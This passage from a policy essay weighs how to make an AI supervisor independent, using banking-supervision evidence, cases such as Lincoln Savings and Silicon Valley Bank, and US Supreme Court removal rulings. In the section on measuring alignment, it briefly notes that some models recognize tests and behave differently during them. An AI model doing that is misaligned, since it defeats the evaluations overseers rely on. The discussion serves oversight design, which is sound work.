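Supervisors also use force in a way that central banks setting interest rates do not. Quintyn and Taylor point out that a supervisor who revokes a bank's license uses the state's coercive power against particular private citizens. They conclude that this power calls for stronger accountability and well-paid staff of proven integrity, and they reject it as a reason to withhold independence. An AI supervisor that could block a release would have similar power over perhaps a dozen companies, all well known to politicians.

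The theory also assumes that politicians push in one direction, toward more inflation or more leniency. In AI they may push either way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that the company thought were harsher than the safety problems justified. Insulating a supervisor from politicians would protect developers from sudden harsh measures and the public from political favors, which gives both a reason to support independence.

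### Four kinds of independence and a way to score them

Quintyn and Taylor divide independence into four parts:

- Regulatory independence is the freedom to write technical rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold, without a minister's approval.
- Supervisory independence is the freedom to handle individual firms: to inspect them, punish them, and grant or withdraw their licenses. Quintyn and Taylor call it crucial but difficult to guarantee, because interference can be subtle and much of the work happens out of public view. They recommend protecting examiners from personal lawsuits, paying them properly, and limiting how long a firm can drag out an appeal.
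- Institutional independence concerns the agency's leaders. Clear rules should govern their appointment and dismissal, ideally with two branches of government involved, and a commission of experts should make the decisions.
- Budgetary independence is control over the size and use of the agency's money.

Fraccaroli and colleagues built an index that quantifies most of this. The table shows its parts and the score for the UK's PRA.

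| Part of the index | Earns 0 | Earns 1 | PRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The executive | A body outside electoral politics | 0 |
| Who can remove the head | The executive | A body outside electoral politics | 0 |
| Length of the head's term | Three years or less, or unspecified | More than six years | 1 |
| Rules | Need government approval | Need no approval | 1 |
| Budget | Needs government approval | Needs no approval | 1 |

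The scores for appointment, removal and term can also fall between 0 and 1, and their average counts as one item. The PRA's total is therefore (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 + 1 + 1, or 2.33 out of 3. The Under Secretary in the *FRONTIER Act* would score 0 for appointment because the Commerce secretary would appoint them.

The index has no item for supervisory independence, which Quintyn and Taylor consider crucial. The omission is understandable because statutes seldom contain evidence of informal contact between politicians and supervisors. As a result, the index covers the legal framework for decisions about firms but not the decisions themselves.

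A supervisor's independence in practice can differ greatly from its independence in law. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, scores low because it is under the finance ministry, yet the IMF found no evidence that the ministry had influenced its decisions about banks. Australia's parliament can strike down its supervisor's standards, but had never done so when the IMF looked in 2019. Turkey's supervisor had strong legal independence, but the IMF still worried about how many ways the government could influence it.

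### What comparisons between countries have found

Fraccaroli and colleagues (2020) followed more than 3,000 banks in about 40 countries from 1999 to 2019. In the year after a country strengthened its supervisor's independence, the share of loans not being repaid as agreed was 2.8 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the economy and the type of bank. The average share was 5.8%, so this would mean nearly halving bad loans within a year, a surprisingly large effect for a new appointment procedure.

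Loans also ended up an estimated 16% lower than they would otherwise have been. The paper reports the fall as 0.18 percent, but it measures loan growth in logarithms, where a fall of 0.18 is about 16%. Changes this large suggest that reforms often coincided with something bigger, such as a clean-up after a crisis.

The final version of the research covers 98 countries and has a more believable result. Sowerbutts reports that each extra point on the index was associated with a share of bad loans 0.4 percentage points lower. A point is a large change, equal on the earlier scale to completely freeing a supervisor from government approval of its budget. The link held for large and small banks and for rich and poor countries, and was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor. The researchers found no such link for central banks' independence in monetary policy.

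The finding depends on how researchers measure independence. In their 2025 conference slides, *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?*, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth report that the link disappeared when they used other researchers' indices. They argue that those indices also measure other things, such as whether a supervisor is legally liable for its actions. They also report a weaker benefit where supervisors had very wide powers. During crashes in bank shares, independence seemed to limit the rise in bad loans, but this result was no longer statistically significant when they used a standard list of banking crises instead.

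In contrast, a comparison of 102 countries by Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), *The economic crisis*, found that those with better supervisory governance had less resilient economies during the crisis in 2008 and 2009. According to a column on VoxEU, the crisis severely affected 11 of the 15 countries with the highest governance scores, including all of the top five. The study's governance index averages independence with accountability, so the study cannot separate their effects. Countries with model banking laws also tended to have large banks that traded heavily with the United States, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. Still, the results challenge the expectation that good statutes would prevent a crisis, and Quintyn had been one of the leading advocates of such statutes.

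In *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Barth, Caprio and Levine caution against relying too heavily on direct supervision, based on tentative results from 107 countries. Banks did better where the rules forced them to disclose accurate information and gave private investors the means and incentives to discipline them. This approach looks weaker for AI, because a developer's shareholders would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Moving supervision between institutions seems to achieve little. In a study of 116 countries from 1970 to 2016, Fraccaroli found that bad loans did not differ significantly by whether a central bank, another agency or both supervised the banks.

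None of these comparisons can show that independence caused the result. Governments choose when to reform, and many reformed in 2011 and 2012, probably in response to the financial crisis. Bad loans would have fallen as those economies recovered, even without the reforms. Countries that respect their supervisors' independence may also have better courts and more careful bankers.

Bad loans are also a flawed measure of supervision, because a strict examiner makes banks report bad loans that a lenient one would let them hide. Agarwal and colleagues found that American banks reported more bad loans when federal examiners took their turn. A fall in reported bad loans can therefore mean either safer lending or a more lenient supervisor.

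### Elections and bank closures

Elections provide a better test, because the law usually fixes their dates long before anyone knows which banks will be in trouble. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its license before an election than after one.

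Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, found the same pattern in the United States. They studied 22,230 commercial banks between 1976 and 2010, of which 1,966 failed. State-chartered banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. The effect more than doubled where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, which suggests that bank failures are harder to delay when opponents hold some power in the legislature.

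Federally chartered banks are the most useful comparison because governors have no authority over their charters. Liu and Ngo found no significant change in these banks' failure rate before the same elections. The contrast with state-chartered banks is what one would expect if distance from the governor mattered, but federally chartered banks also tend to be larger and less dependent on one state's economy.

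The raw numbers show a less striking difference. Of the 3,995 American banks and thrifts that failed between 1934 and 2012, 941 failed in the year before an election for governor and 963 in the year after. The gap is clear only when Liu and Ngo leave out the crises of 1986–1992 and 2007–2010, which account for 71% of all the failures. Without those years, there were 236 failures in the year before an election and 386 in the year after. They argue that in a crisis a governor can blame someone else, and that the failures are too severe to postpone. Their main estimates include the crisis years, but the effect is much stronger after adjusting for each state's economy.

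*Political Incentives for Regulatory Forbearance*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California San Diego, comes closest to testing independence directly.

 

In some American states a political appointee chairs the agency that supervises banks, while in others the supervisor is independent of elected officials. According to the thesis, state-chartered banks under a political appointee paid more to borrow and to raise money from shareholders than both federally chartered banks in the same state and state-chartered banks under independent supervisors. Investors apparently charged extra because they trusted the supervisor less. The gap widened as an election for governor approached, and the banks under political appointees were disproportionately likely to fail just after the election.

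Evidence from other countries is more mixed. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) found that fewer banks failed in the twelve months before presidential elections between 2002 and 2020. If politics were the reason, the pattern should have been stronger for the banks whose failure would have hurt politicians most, but it was not.

*The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2016) found no connection between elections and the timing of distress at German savings banks, which local governments own. But in 148 cases of distress between 1994 and 2010, local politicians were about 30% less likely to rescue a bank with taxpayers' money in the year before an election than in the year after. The alternative was a rescue by the regional savings bank association, which imposed a restructuring plan. Banks that local politicians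 rescued went through less restructuring and performed considerably worse afterwards.

The election studies support the conclusion that people who are about to face voters should not decide when a failing bank closes or who pays for it. That is an argument for supervisory independence in Quintyn and Taylor's sense. The studies provide much less evidence on whether a legislature should also give up control of a supervisor's rules or its total budget.

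### Lincoln Savings and Silicon Valley Bank

Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California thrift, is the best-known American case of political interference. In 1987 its supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, was investigating its risky investments. Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln, had raised or given $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five US senators. The five met the regulators that April to press them about the investigation. The following month the Bank Board's San Francisco examiners recommended seizing Lincoln, but a new chairman in Washington did not act and later took the case away from them. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989. Liu and Ngo put the cost to the federal government at more than $3 billion. The Senate's ethics committee found that three of the senators had interfered improperly and criticized the other two for poor judgment.

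The Bank Board was legally an independent agency at the time, but this did not stop senators from meeting its staff or require its chairman to back the staff.

The FDIC had a similar experience in January 2009, when it tried to seize AmTrust, a thrift in Cleveland. According to Liu and Ngo, an Ohio congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to block the seizure. The FDIC closed AmTrust eleven months later, after its equity had fallen by $667 million over the year, and the failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

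The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that an independent supervisor can be slow to act even without pressure from politicians. The bank's supervisor, the Federal Reserve, sets its own budget, and its governors serve fourteen-year terms. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

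In April 2023, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses, and 31 of their warnings were still open when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had begun preparing an enforcement action over its risk management the previous summer but had not finished it. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr traced this partly to a 2018 law that loosened requirements for banks of that size and partly to a change of policy by the Fed's own leaders.

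Politicians did influence the examiners, but through legislation and the choice of leaders, which no democracy would put entirely beyond elected officials' control. The more immediate failure was that supervisors lacked the will to act. The Business Standard's *Financial stability needs supervisors with the ability and will to act* recommends clear internal procedures for escalating problems. Independence alone would not make officials follow up on warnings, but an AI supervisor could, for example, require a senior official to act on an overdue warning by a fixed date or explain in writing why not.

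### Holding an independent supervisor to account

The main objection to insulating a supervisor is that voters cannot easily correct it. American critics have called independent agencies a "fourth branch of government". Quintyn and Taylor reply that accountability makes independence workable, and list seven requirements for it. The law should define the agency's powers, its objectives, its relations with the other branches of government, and how its leaders are appointed and removed. The agency should account for its spending, make decisions as openly as it can without revealing business secrets, and know in advance when and how the government may override it.

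In *Clinical supervision*, a speech he gave while running the PRA, Woods (2026) compares a bank supervisor to a doctor who relies on judgment and the patient's trust. He accepts that supervisors' broad powers are open to abuse without strong safeguards, and considers clear rules and court review essential.

The potential for abuse would be greater in AI. Examiners would see unreleased models, their security flaws and their developers' most valuable methods. An official could delay a release to punish a company whose chief executive had criticized the agency, or hint that approval would come faster if a model answered political questions differently. Someone could pass one developer's methods to another, or keep a dangerous capability for the government's own use. A delay would be especially hard to challenge, because the official would only need to cite a safety concern that outsiders cannot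 check.

Political control would not remove these dangers, since a president or minister could order the same abuses. Fraccaroli and colleagues cite research that found more corruption in bank lending where supervisors had greater powers. The researchers attributed this to powerful supervisors' greater dependence on their governments. It would be better to make misuse easier to detect, though each of the usual methods would need some adapting.

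Regular reports to the legislature let elected politicians question the agency's overall record. Politicians can also use the reporting process to seek favors for particular companies. The senators who intervened with bank regulators on behalf of Charles Keating said they were only helping a constituent. The law could let legislators ask about any policy but require the agency to publish a record of every contact they make about a particular developer.

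Courts can overturn an unlawful decision to block a release, but a developer that waits a year for a ruling is delayed by a year even if it wins. A judge would need to hear the challenge within weeks, with technical advisers who have security clearance. The model should normally stay unreleased until the ruling, since a court cannot recall a model once its developer has published it.

An outside auditor could examine a sample of confidential files each year, including cases where the supervisor decided to do nothing. The auditor should also check the electronic record of who opened which developer's files, because a leak could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

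Supervisory decisions may be easier to publish in AI than in banking. Bank supervisors keep their ratings secret partly because a bad rating could start a run on deposits, and AI developers have no depositors. An AI supervisor could publish its decisions and reasons, leaving out trade secrets and withholding details of any security flaw until the developer had fixed it.

A second agency would provide a further check. The VoxEU column uses a model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort to argue that two agencies with different tasks are harder to capture than one, because neither controls all the information. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could keep testing models while a separate supervisor decided what to do about the results. If the supervisor approved a model that had tested badly, the center would know. Having two agencies would duplicate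 some work and create a second place from which secrets could leak.

### What could an AI supervisor's target be?

An AI supervisor would be easier to hold accountable if it had something like a central bank's inflation target. The public would learn almost nothing about its performance by counting catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% under a good supervisor and 2% under a poor one. The good supervisor has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the poor supervisor has an 82% chance, so such a decade would be only weak evidence of good supervision.

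*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes three measures, modeled on international bank capital rules, for deciding how many safeguards a model needs. But a legislature might be tempted to judge the supervisor by them as well.

His "effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system so far. An existing model's score therefore falls whenever a rival releases a model more autonomous than any before it, even though the existing model is no safer. A supervisor could appear to reduce risk only because newer models were more autonomous.

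"Cumulative red-team hours" counts the time that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by their independence and their access. Mehta suggests an access weight of 1 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it prompts, though he calls these numbers placeholders. A thousand hours would count as 200 if fully independent outsiders did the testing using only prompts, and as 300 if the developer's own staff did it with full access and an independence weight of 0.3. This measures effort, so a supervisor could meet a target for hours without finding anything.

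The "alignment robustness score" measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. Of the three measures, it comes closest to measuring an outcome, but some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it. Developers would also train for whatever the test contained, and a supervisor that depended on the score would have little reason to make the test harder.

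Measuring how well the supervisor does its work may be more practical. The public could see how long serious warnings stay open. At Silicon Valley Bank, this figure would have looked bad well before the bank failed. Two teams could also examine the same model separately, much as state and federal examiners take turns examining American banks, and an auditor could investigate any large difference between their conclusions.

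An outside body could also give examiners models with planted flaws and publish each year the share of the flaws they find. This would measure the examiners' performance without waiting for a disaster. The test would be fair only if the examiners did not know which models had planted flaws, and if the outside body kept changing the flaws to match the dangers of newer models.

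## Can US law still insulate an AI supervisor from the president?

For most of the past century, Congress insulated regulators from the president mainly through removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended this protection for almost every federal agency that enforces the law. Congress could still write it into a bill for an AI supervisor, but a court would very probably strike it down, so insulating the agency now requires another method.

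### From Humphrey's Executor to Collins

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon after, his executor sued for the unpaid salary, and in 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. The Court had held in 1926, in a case about an Oregon postmaster, that presidents could dismiss purely executive officials at will. But the justices thought the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so Congress could protect its commissioners from such dismissal.

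Humphrey was hardly the neutral expert that defenders of independent agencies have in mind. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes him as a former Republican congressman with close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

*Humphrey's Executor* became the legal basis for dozens of agencies. The Court began to cut it back in 2010 with *Free Enterprise Fund*, a case about the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Only the SEC could dismiss the board's members, and only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court ruled that these two layers of protection together were unconstitutional.

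In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court ruled that Congress could not bar the president from firing the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) without cause. *Collins* (2021) applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That agency had narrower powers than the CFPB, but the Court refused to rank agencies by importance. Giving an AI supervisor narrow powers therefore would not have allowed Congress to protect a sole director from being fired without cause.

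A commission with several members still looked safe. In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice John Roberts had suggested that Congress could solve the CFPB's problem by turning the bureau into such a commission. Six years later, he wrote the opinion that ruled out this solution.

### What the Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Members of at least eight independent agencies went to court over such dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

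On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person. The president needs assistants to carry out the laws, and must be able to dismiss them in order to answer for what they do. Voters can then blame the president for an agency's mistakes, which they cannot do if the agency answers to nobody they elect. According to Roberts, the First Congress accepted this power to dismiss when it set up the first government departments in 1789.

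Roberts then explained that the FTC's power is executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and files lawsuits for the United States. An AI supervisor on the banking model would do most of this and could also hold up a company's main product, so it is hard to imagine a court treating it more generously. The Court also overruled whatever, if anything, earlier cases had left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

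The majority left room for independence in two ways. Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, and Roberts cited an earlier case that distinguished powers to investigate and inform from the power to sue. He also said the ruling did not settle the Federal Reserve's position, because the Fed may belong to an older tradition of central banks outside presidential control. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not that part.

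Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress had been protecting commissioners since it created a railroad regulator in 1887. More than a dozen presidents had accepted the practice, and the Court had approved it in 1935. She accused the majority of a bait and switch, because Congress had given these agencies great power in the belief that no president could control them, and the president would now control both the agencies and that power.

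Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this worry. He observed that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second agency and prosecution under a regulation from a third. AI developers experienced a mild form of this in the June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Gorsuch's remedy was for Congress and the courts to take back the legislative and judicial powers that agencies now hold.

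The ruling may also affect officials below the top of an agency. Roberts did not discuss the job protections of lower officials, but Sotomayor noted that the government's lawyer did not deny that his argument extended to some of them, and perhaps to career civil servants. For a supervisor, this could matter more than whether the president can fire its head, because examiners find the problems and may not report them if they can be fired for doing so.

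In earlier removal cases, the Court struck down the unlawful removal protection and left the rest of the statute in force, and Roberts defended this approach again in *Slaughter*. If Congress now created an independent AI supervisor, a court would probably do the same, leaving the president in charge of an agency that could read developers' secrets and block their releases. Legislators who want to grant such powers only to an independent body should say so in the law. They could provide, for example, that if the agency's head loses protection from removal, the agency must get a court order before blocking a model.

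### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result, by five votes to four, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she took office. She denied wrongdoing. The accusation came from the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose office had lost its removal protection in *Collins*.

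The Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. Roberts added that whether misconduct justifies removal depends on how serious it is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Otherwise, a president could use any misstep as a pretext for removing a governor whose votes on interest rates he disliked.

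Cook's victory was limited. Roberts noted that the president could try again with a proper procedure, and Trump replied that he would take "appropriate action", according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court Says Fed's Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026). The justices did not decide whether the allegation would justify dismissal.

The Court did decide that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception, for now, to the rule in *Slaughter*. The majority based the exception on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which no president could fully control. The Court had hinted at the exception in an unsigned 2025 order that called the Fed a "uniquely structured,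 quasi-private entity". Justice Elena Kagan answered that the Fed's independence had the same legal foundation as that of the agencies whose members the order let Trump dismiss, as Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025) reports.

Putting the AI supervisor inside the Fed would give it leaders with fourteen-year terms, a budget that Congress does not vote on, and experienced examiners, but might not insulate it from the president. The Court protected the Fed because of its role in monetary policy, which has nothing to do with testing AI models. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that justices on both sides in *Cook* left open how much executive power the Fed can exercise while keeping its protection. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor asked what would happen if Congress gave the Fed functions beyond its historical ones, and mentioned its existing power to seek fines of up to $1 million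 a day, a much smaller addition than AI supervision would be.

A court might then hold that the president can remove the Fed's AI officials at will but not its governors. Worse, a challenger could argue that the added power takes the whole Fed outside its historical tradition. Protecting an AI agency does not justify risking the independence of monetary policy.

Presidents also have more influence over the Fed's supervision than over its interest rates. Michael Barr gave up his title as vice chair for supervision in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, to avoid a dispute over whether the president could remove him from that role. He remained a governor. Trump then chose a successor who favored lighter regulation.

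### White House review of independent agencies

Trump began directing the independent agencies long before *Slaughter*. His executive order of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, requires them to submit significant rules to a White House office for review before publication. Earlier presidents had required this only of ordinary executive agencies. The order also requires agency heads to consult the White House on their priorities and forbids their staff to take a legal position that contradicts the president or the attorney general.

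The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy but expressly covers its supervision of banks. That distinction would leave an AI supervisor within the Fed exposed to presidential control.

Review of rules would affect a supervisor less than it affects an agency that governs mainly by rulemaking, since an examiner's request for a developer's test results is not a rule. Control over spending and legal interpretation would affect a supervisor more. Under the order, the White House budget office can adjust what an independent agency spends on particular activities, so far as the law allows. Suppose a levy gave an AI supervisor $200 million a year. The budget office might try to bar it from spending any of that on tests of models that developers use only internally, and the attorney general might advise that the statute does not cover such models. The supervisor would then still have the full $200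 million but could not spend it on work the president opposed.

### How the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost the use of its money

When Congress created the CFPB in 2010, it gave the bureau two defenses, removal protection for its director and money from outside the appropriations process. The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Fed must transfer that amount from its earnings, up to a cap. The cap started at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses and rose with labor costs, reaching about $823 million for fiscal 2025.

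A trade group of payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a law is a valid appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the agency may spend it. A standing law that let an AI supervisor collect a levy and spend it on examinations should pass the same test.

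But *Seila Law* had already removed the first defense, and in February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, the bureau's acting head. Vought ordered the staff to stop nearly all work and told the Fed that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter because it had over $700 million in hand. In April the bureau tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the dismissals. An appeals panel ruled against her in August, and in December the full appeals court threw out the panel's ruling to hear the case itself.

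In July 2025, Congress also passed a budget law that lowered the Fed's maximum transfer to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The new maximum was about $446 million. Funding from the Fed had spared the bureau a yearly vote on its budget, but a majority in Congress could still cut that funding by passing a single law.

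In November the Justice Department advised that the Fed's "combined earnings", the source of the bureau's money, meant profits. The Fed had been making losses since 2022, so on this reading the bureau could draw nothing. The judge rejected this new theory on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million.

Funding outside appropriations thus protects an agency from Congress but does little to protect it from its own head. It can also help a president who wants the agency to do less. When Congress appropriates a sum for a purpose, a 1974 law restricts the president's power to withhold it, although the Trump administration has disputed the limits. Vought could request less money for the CFPB without having to withhold any. The OCC is also funded outside appropriations, and it could cut staff without a vote in Congress.

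The weakest part of the CFPB's design is that its director decides how much money the agency needs. An AI statute could avoid this by ordering the Treasury to collect a sum set in the law from developers and transfer it to the supervisor on the same date every year. The supervisor's head might still refuse to spend the money, so the law would also need to list the minimum work the agency must do, such as one full examination of every covered developer each year.

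### Can a private board escape the president?

Mark Thomas expects the private board in his AI version of FINRA to provide the protection from politics that a federal agency no longer can. He calls the board "beyond presidential removal power" because only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

Whether a private board can hold so much power depends on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from letting private parties bind others unless a government body stays in control. Two Supreme Court cases on coal show where the limit lies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would bind every producer in their district. Congress then passed a new law under which local boards of producers only proposed prices, and a federal commission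 could approve, change or reject them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

The Supreme Court's most recent decision on the nondelegation doctrine, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a levy that telephone companies pay to fund services in rural areas, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit company estimates the costs and collects the money, while the Federal Communications Commission approves the rate. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 because the company only advises and the commission decides. It also accepted a levy with no dollar limit because the law gave the commission enough guidance about what to fund. The decision supports a levy on AI developers, but gives much less support to a private board with real power over them.

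Enforcement is harder to delegate. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA tried to expel a Utah brokerage firm through an expedited process. Since brokers have to belong to FINRA, expulsion would probably have closed the firm. A federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC reviewed the case, but it let the rest of FINRA's case go ahead. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have stopped the case entirely.

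An AI board that blocked a release might face the same objection. It could answer that the order would not put the developer out of business, since the developer would keep selling its existing models. It would be safer for the government agency to confirm each refusal within a few days.

Horse racing shows the legal risk of letting a private body write rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write the sport's safety and anti-doping rules under FTC oversight. An appeals court held in 2022 that the FTC had too little control because it could not rewrite the authority's rules, and within six weeks Congress gave it that power. Courts then disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. Each fix to the law made it easier to defend by moving power from the authority to the government.

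A Cato Institute commentary on proposals for an AI FINRA describes the same dilemma. If the government supervises a private regulator loosely, private people exercise public power without answering for it. If it supervises closely, the regulator acquires the approvals, appeals and delays it was supposed to avoid. The commentary recommends several specialist evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the field, with all coercive decisions left to the government or subject to its prompt review. That would satisfy the courts more easily, but after *Slaughter* it would leave every coercive decision with officials whom the president can dismiss.

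Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA itself is unconstitutional and that no amount of supervision would cure the problem. People who enforce federal law are officers of the United States, and the Constitution lets them take office only through certain procedures, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Nobody at FINRA has gone through them. The foundation has made this argument to a court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

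Courts have upheld the arrangement between FINRA's predecessor and the SEC since the 1950s, so Morgan is asking for a large change. But if he won, the members of Thomas's board would need proper appointments because they exercise executive power, and under *Slaughter* the president could dismiss them for the same reason.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas takes a position between the two in his 2026 paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he sees a serious case, much like Thomas's, for giving private experts a large regulatory role because of their expertise and speed. But he considers the case incomplete because earlier experiments with this kind of regulation ran into repeated failures and constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

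Frazier's caution seems right. Thomas's board could probably survive a court challenge if it stayed clearly subordinate to the agency above it. Under his plan, the agency would approve the board's rules and budget, veto candidates for its seats, hear appeals and enforce the rules itself when necessary. The agency could rewrite rules only on listed subjects and would have to give reasons, which a court could review. But the board members' protection from dismissal by the president matters less as the agency's control over the board grows.

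Suppose the board refuses to clear a dangerous model and the developer's chief executive is a friend of the president. The developer appeals to the agency, whose head fears being fired, and the agency reverses the decision. A court could review the reversal, but the developer has no reason to sue and members of the public may lack legal standing. If the president instead wanted to punish a developer whose model the board had cleared, the agency could reverse that decision too, but the developer would sue. A private board therefore protects developers from political punishment better than it protects the public from political favors. Giving the board a right to challenge reversals in court would reduce this imbalance, if courts allowed it.

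The board would also have to be private in more than name. Congress called the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* a private nonprofit corporation, but the parties agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC appointed its members. Thomas's arrangement avoids government appointment by letting sitting members choose their successors. How well such a board would resist influence from its own industry is a separate problem.

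### The remaining routes

A state regulator is the only body with coercive power whose head the president plainly cannot dismiss, because *Slaughter* concerns only the federal executive. New York's new office is the nearest example. A state agency answers to its governor instead, and state-chartered banks have been less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor. A state legislature could protect the agency's head from removal if the state's constitution allowed it. Even then, the agency would depend on the federal government for classified information about threats, and Congress could override the state's law.

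Congress could also accept that the president will control a federal supervisor and make that control harder to hide. It could fix the agency's levy for several years, require Senate confirmation of its head, and require the agency to publish its test results and the reasons for its decisions. It could also require a public record of any contact with the agency about particular developers by legislators or the White House. A president could still dismiss the head for refusing a favor, but the law would require the request to be recorded.

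Courts can enforce a deadline in an AI supervisor's statute for publishing a report much more easily than a duty to be thorough. Senate confirmation would do little if the president could install an acting head for months, as Trump did with Vought. The CFPB's statute names its deputy director as the stand-in, but in 2017 a judge let Trump choose someone else under a general law on vacancies. An AI statute would have to say that the general law does not apply. The government could also classify a finding that a model helps with biological weapons, so the most important results might never reach the public. The statute could require the agency to send those results to the intelligence committees of Congress.

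*Slaughter* also leaves room for a testing body that works for Congress and has no enforcement power. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, is an example. Its head serves a fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A similar office could test AI models and report the results to Congress, including when the supervisor had cleared a model that performed badly, though it could not stop a release. The president could not dismiss the office's head over a report.

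| Route | Protection from the president | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the Federal Reserve | Governors removable only for cause | Courts may confine the protection to monetary policy |
| Private board under a federal agency | President cannot dismiss its members | Agency above it must have the final say |
| State regulator | President has no power over its head | Congress can override state law |
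| Federal agency with fixed money and publication duties | Interference becomes more visible and sometimes unlawful | President can still dismiss its head |
| Testing office under Congress | President cannot dismiss its head | Cannot block a release |

The last two would work best together. The agency would have enforceable powers and predictable money, and the congressional office would have independent knowledge of how the agency used them. This arrangement offers weaker protection than Congress could provide before June 2026, but it does not depend on a legal theory that the Supreme Court has rejected or has yet to accept.

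### Britain and the European Union

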